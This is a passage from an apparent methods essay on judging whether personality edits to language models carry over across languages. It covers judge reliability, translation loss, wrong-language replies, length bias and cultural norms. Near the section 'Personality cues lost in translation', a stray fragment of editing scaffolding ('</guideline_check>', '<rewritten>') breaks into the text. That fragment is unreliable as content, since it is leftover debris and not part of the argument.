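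Researchers often check a judge only in English. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human raters but report no separate check for Korean or Chinese. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash with an English scoring prompt to score both English and Japanese conversations. A second judge scored only the English conversations, and the correlation between its scores and Gemini's ranged from 0.50 for agreeableness to 0.90 for neuroticism. Because a judge can be reliable for one trait but not another, native speakers should rate a sample for each trait in each language. The toxicity experiments left out low-resource languages because they lacked a suitable scorer.

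### Personality cues lost in translation

text's source title if present, and this title has none.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Translating every reply into English before scoring would let researchers use the judge in the language where it works best, but the translation may remove signs of personality. In *Cross-Lingual Attention Distillation with Personality-Informed Generative Augmentation for Multilingual Personality Recognition*, Tan, Kwan and colleagues (2026) studied translation in the other direction. They trained a classifier to recognise writers' traits from English essays, then tested it on GPT-4o's translations into French, Malay, Japanese and Chinese. Accuracy fell from 59% to 53% (guessing would score 50%). On a second dataset, made up of forum posts, it fell from 73% to 58%.

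In another experiment, a classifier trained on all five languages did about as well on the plain translations as on the English originals (55–56% for the essays and 64–66% for the forum posts), so the translations apparently kept most of the information that this classifier could use. The English-trained classifier probably failed because it had not learned what the cues look like in other languages, the same weakness that the depression judges showed.

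Telling GPT-4o the writer's traits before it translated raised the English-trained classifier's accuracy to 57% on the essays and 62% on the forum posts. This may have preserved cues that a plain translation loses, or it may have added new ones. Tan and colleagues tested for added cues by checking whether classifiers could tell the two kinds of translation apart, and the classifiers could not. But if GPT-4o made extraverts sound livelier and introverts quieter, the changes could cancel out on average and the test could miss them. A translator of a model's replies should therefore not know which trait the delta is meant to produce.

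Scoring replies in their original language avoids any loss from translation. If that is impossible, researchers can estimate the loss by translating high-trait and low-trait English replies into Korean and back, then measuring how much the gap between the two groups' scores shrinks.

### Replies that should not count

Even a minority of English replies can distort a transfer ratio considerably. Suppose a high-extraversion delta raises a model's English score from 2.8 to 4.4. On Swahili prompts, the model scores 3.0 before the edit. After it, 60% of the replies are in Swahili and score 3.4, while the other 40% are in English and score 4.4. The average over all replies is 3.8, so the transfer ratio is 0.8 ÷ 1.6, or 0.5. Counting only the Swahili replies gives 0.4 ÷ 1.6, or 0.25.

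To guard against unusable replies, Xie and colleagues ended every question with an instruction to answer in the required language, had GPT-4o check that each numerical answer matched its explanation, and removed invalid answers. When comparing two languages, they used only questions with valid answers in both. A model may fail mainly on the harder questions, and dropping those in one language alone would mean comparing the languages on different sets of questions.

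A model told to reply in Swahili may not do so, so a study also needs a language detector, with a native speaker checking short or mixed replies. It should report the share of usable replies next to the trait score. A delta that makes the usable Swahili replies more extraverted but makes half of all replies unusable has not transferred usefully. No published study appears to have measured how much replies in the wrong language distort personality scores.

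Short replies should be checked separately because they give a judge little evidence, and it may default to a middling score. A judge can also mistake length for a trait. In Contreras's study, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. If a delta lengthens English replies more than Korean ones, a judge may score the difference as extraversion. Comparing replies of similar length would show how much of the effect remains.

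### A missing trait or a different way of showing it

A low score from a good judge can still be misleading if people show the trait differently in that language. Xie and colleagues give the example of turning someone down. A direct "no" may be normal in English, while a Chinese speaker may say that the chances are low but they will think about it. A judge that applies English norms could rate the second answer as unassertive. Tan and colleagues suggest that personality may show more in adjectives and verbs in French, and more in levels of formality and sentence structure in Japanese.

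Nagao and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 to show particular traits while playing different roles, and the results were broadly similar in English and Japanese. But when the model played a neurotic salesperson with instructions to be rational, it seemed less neurotic in Japanese. The model may have failed to express the trait, or it may have expressed it with the restraint that Japanese customers expect from a salesperson. The judge, which used an English prompt, may also have failed to detect the neuroticism.

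Native speakers could help settle such cases. They would read pairs of replies to the same question, one from a high-trait model and one from a low-trait model, and pick the reply that shows more of the trait. If they choose correctly and the automated judge does not, the trait is present but the judge fails to detect it. If they do no better than chance, the model has probably failed to express the trait.

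Text written by people shows what is normal in a language. In *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) compared language models with Wikipedia editors discussing articles in German, English, Spanish, French and Italian. The editors' comments averaged 48 words in German and 80 in Spanish, so a length that suggests reserve in Spanish may be ordinary in German. The models expressed less negative or extreme sentiment than the editors in all five languages, so this difference is unlikely to reflect the norms of one particular language. The dataset has no Big Five scores, so a personality study would also need text from writers with known traits in each language.

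Asking an automated judge to allow for cultural differences is a poor substitute for either method. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates of how acceptable people find various behaviours with survey results from 90 societies. The models underestimated how much the societies differ, and every model still did so when the researchers repeated the test in local languages for 16 societies.
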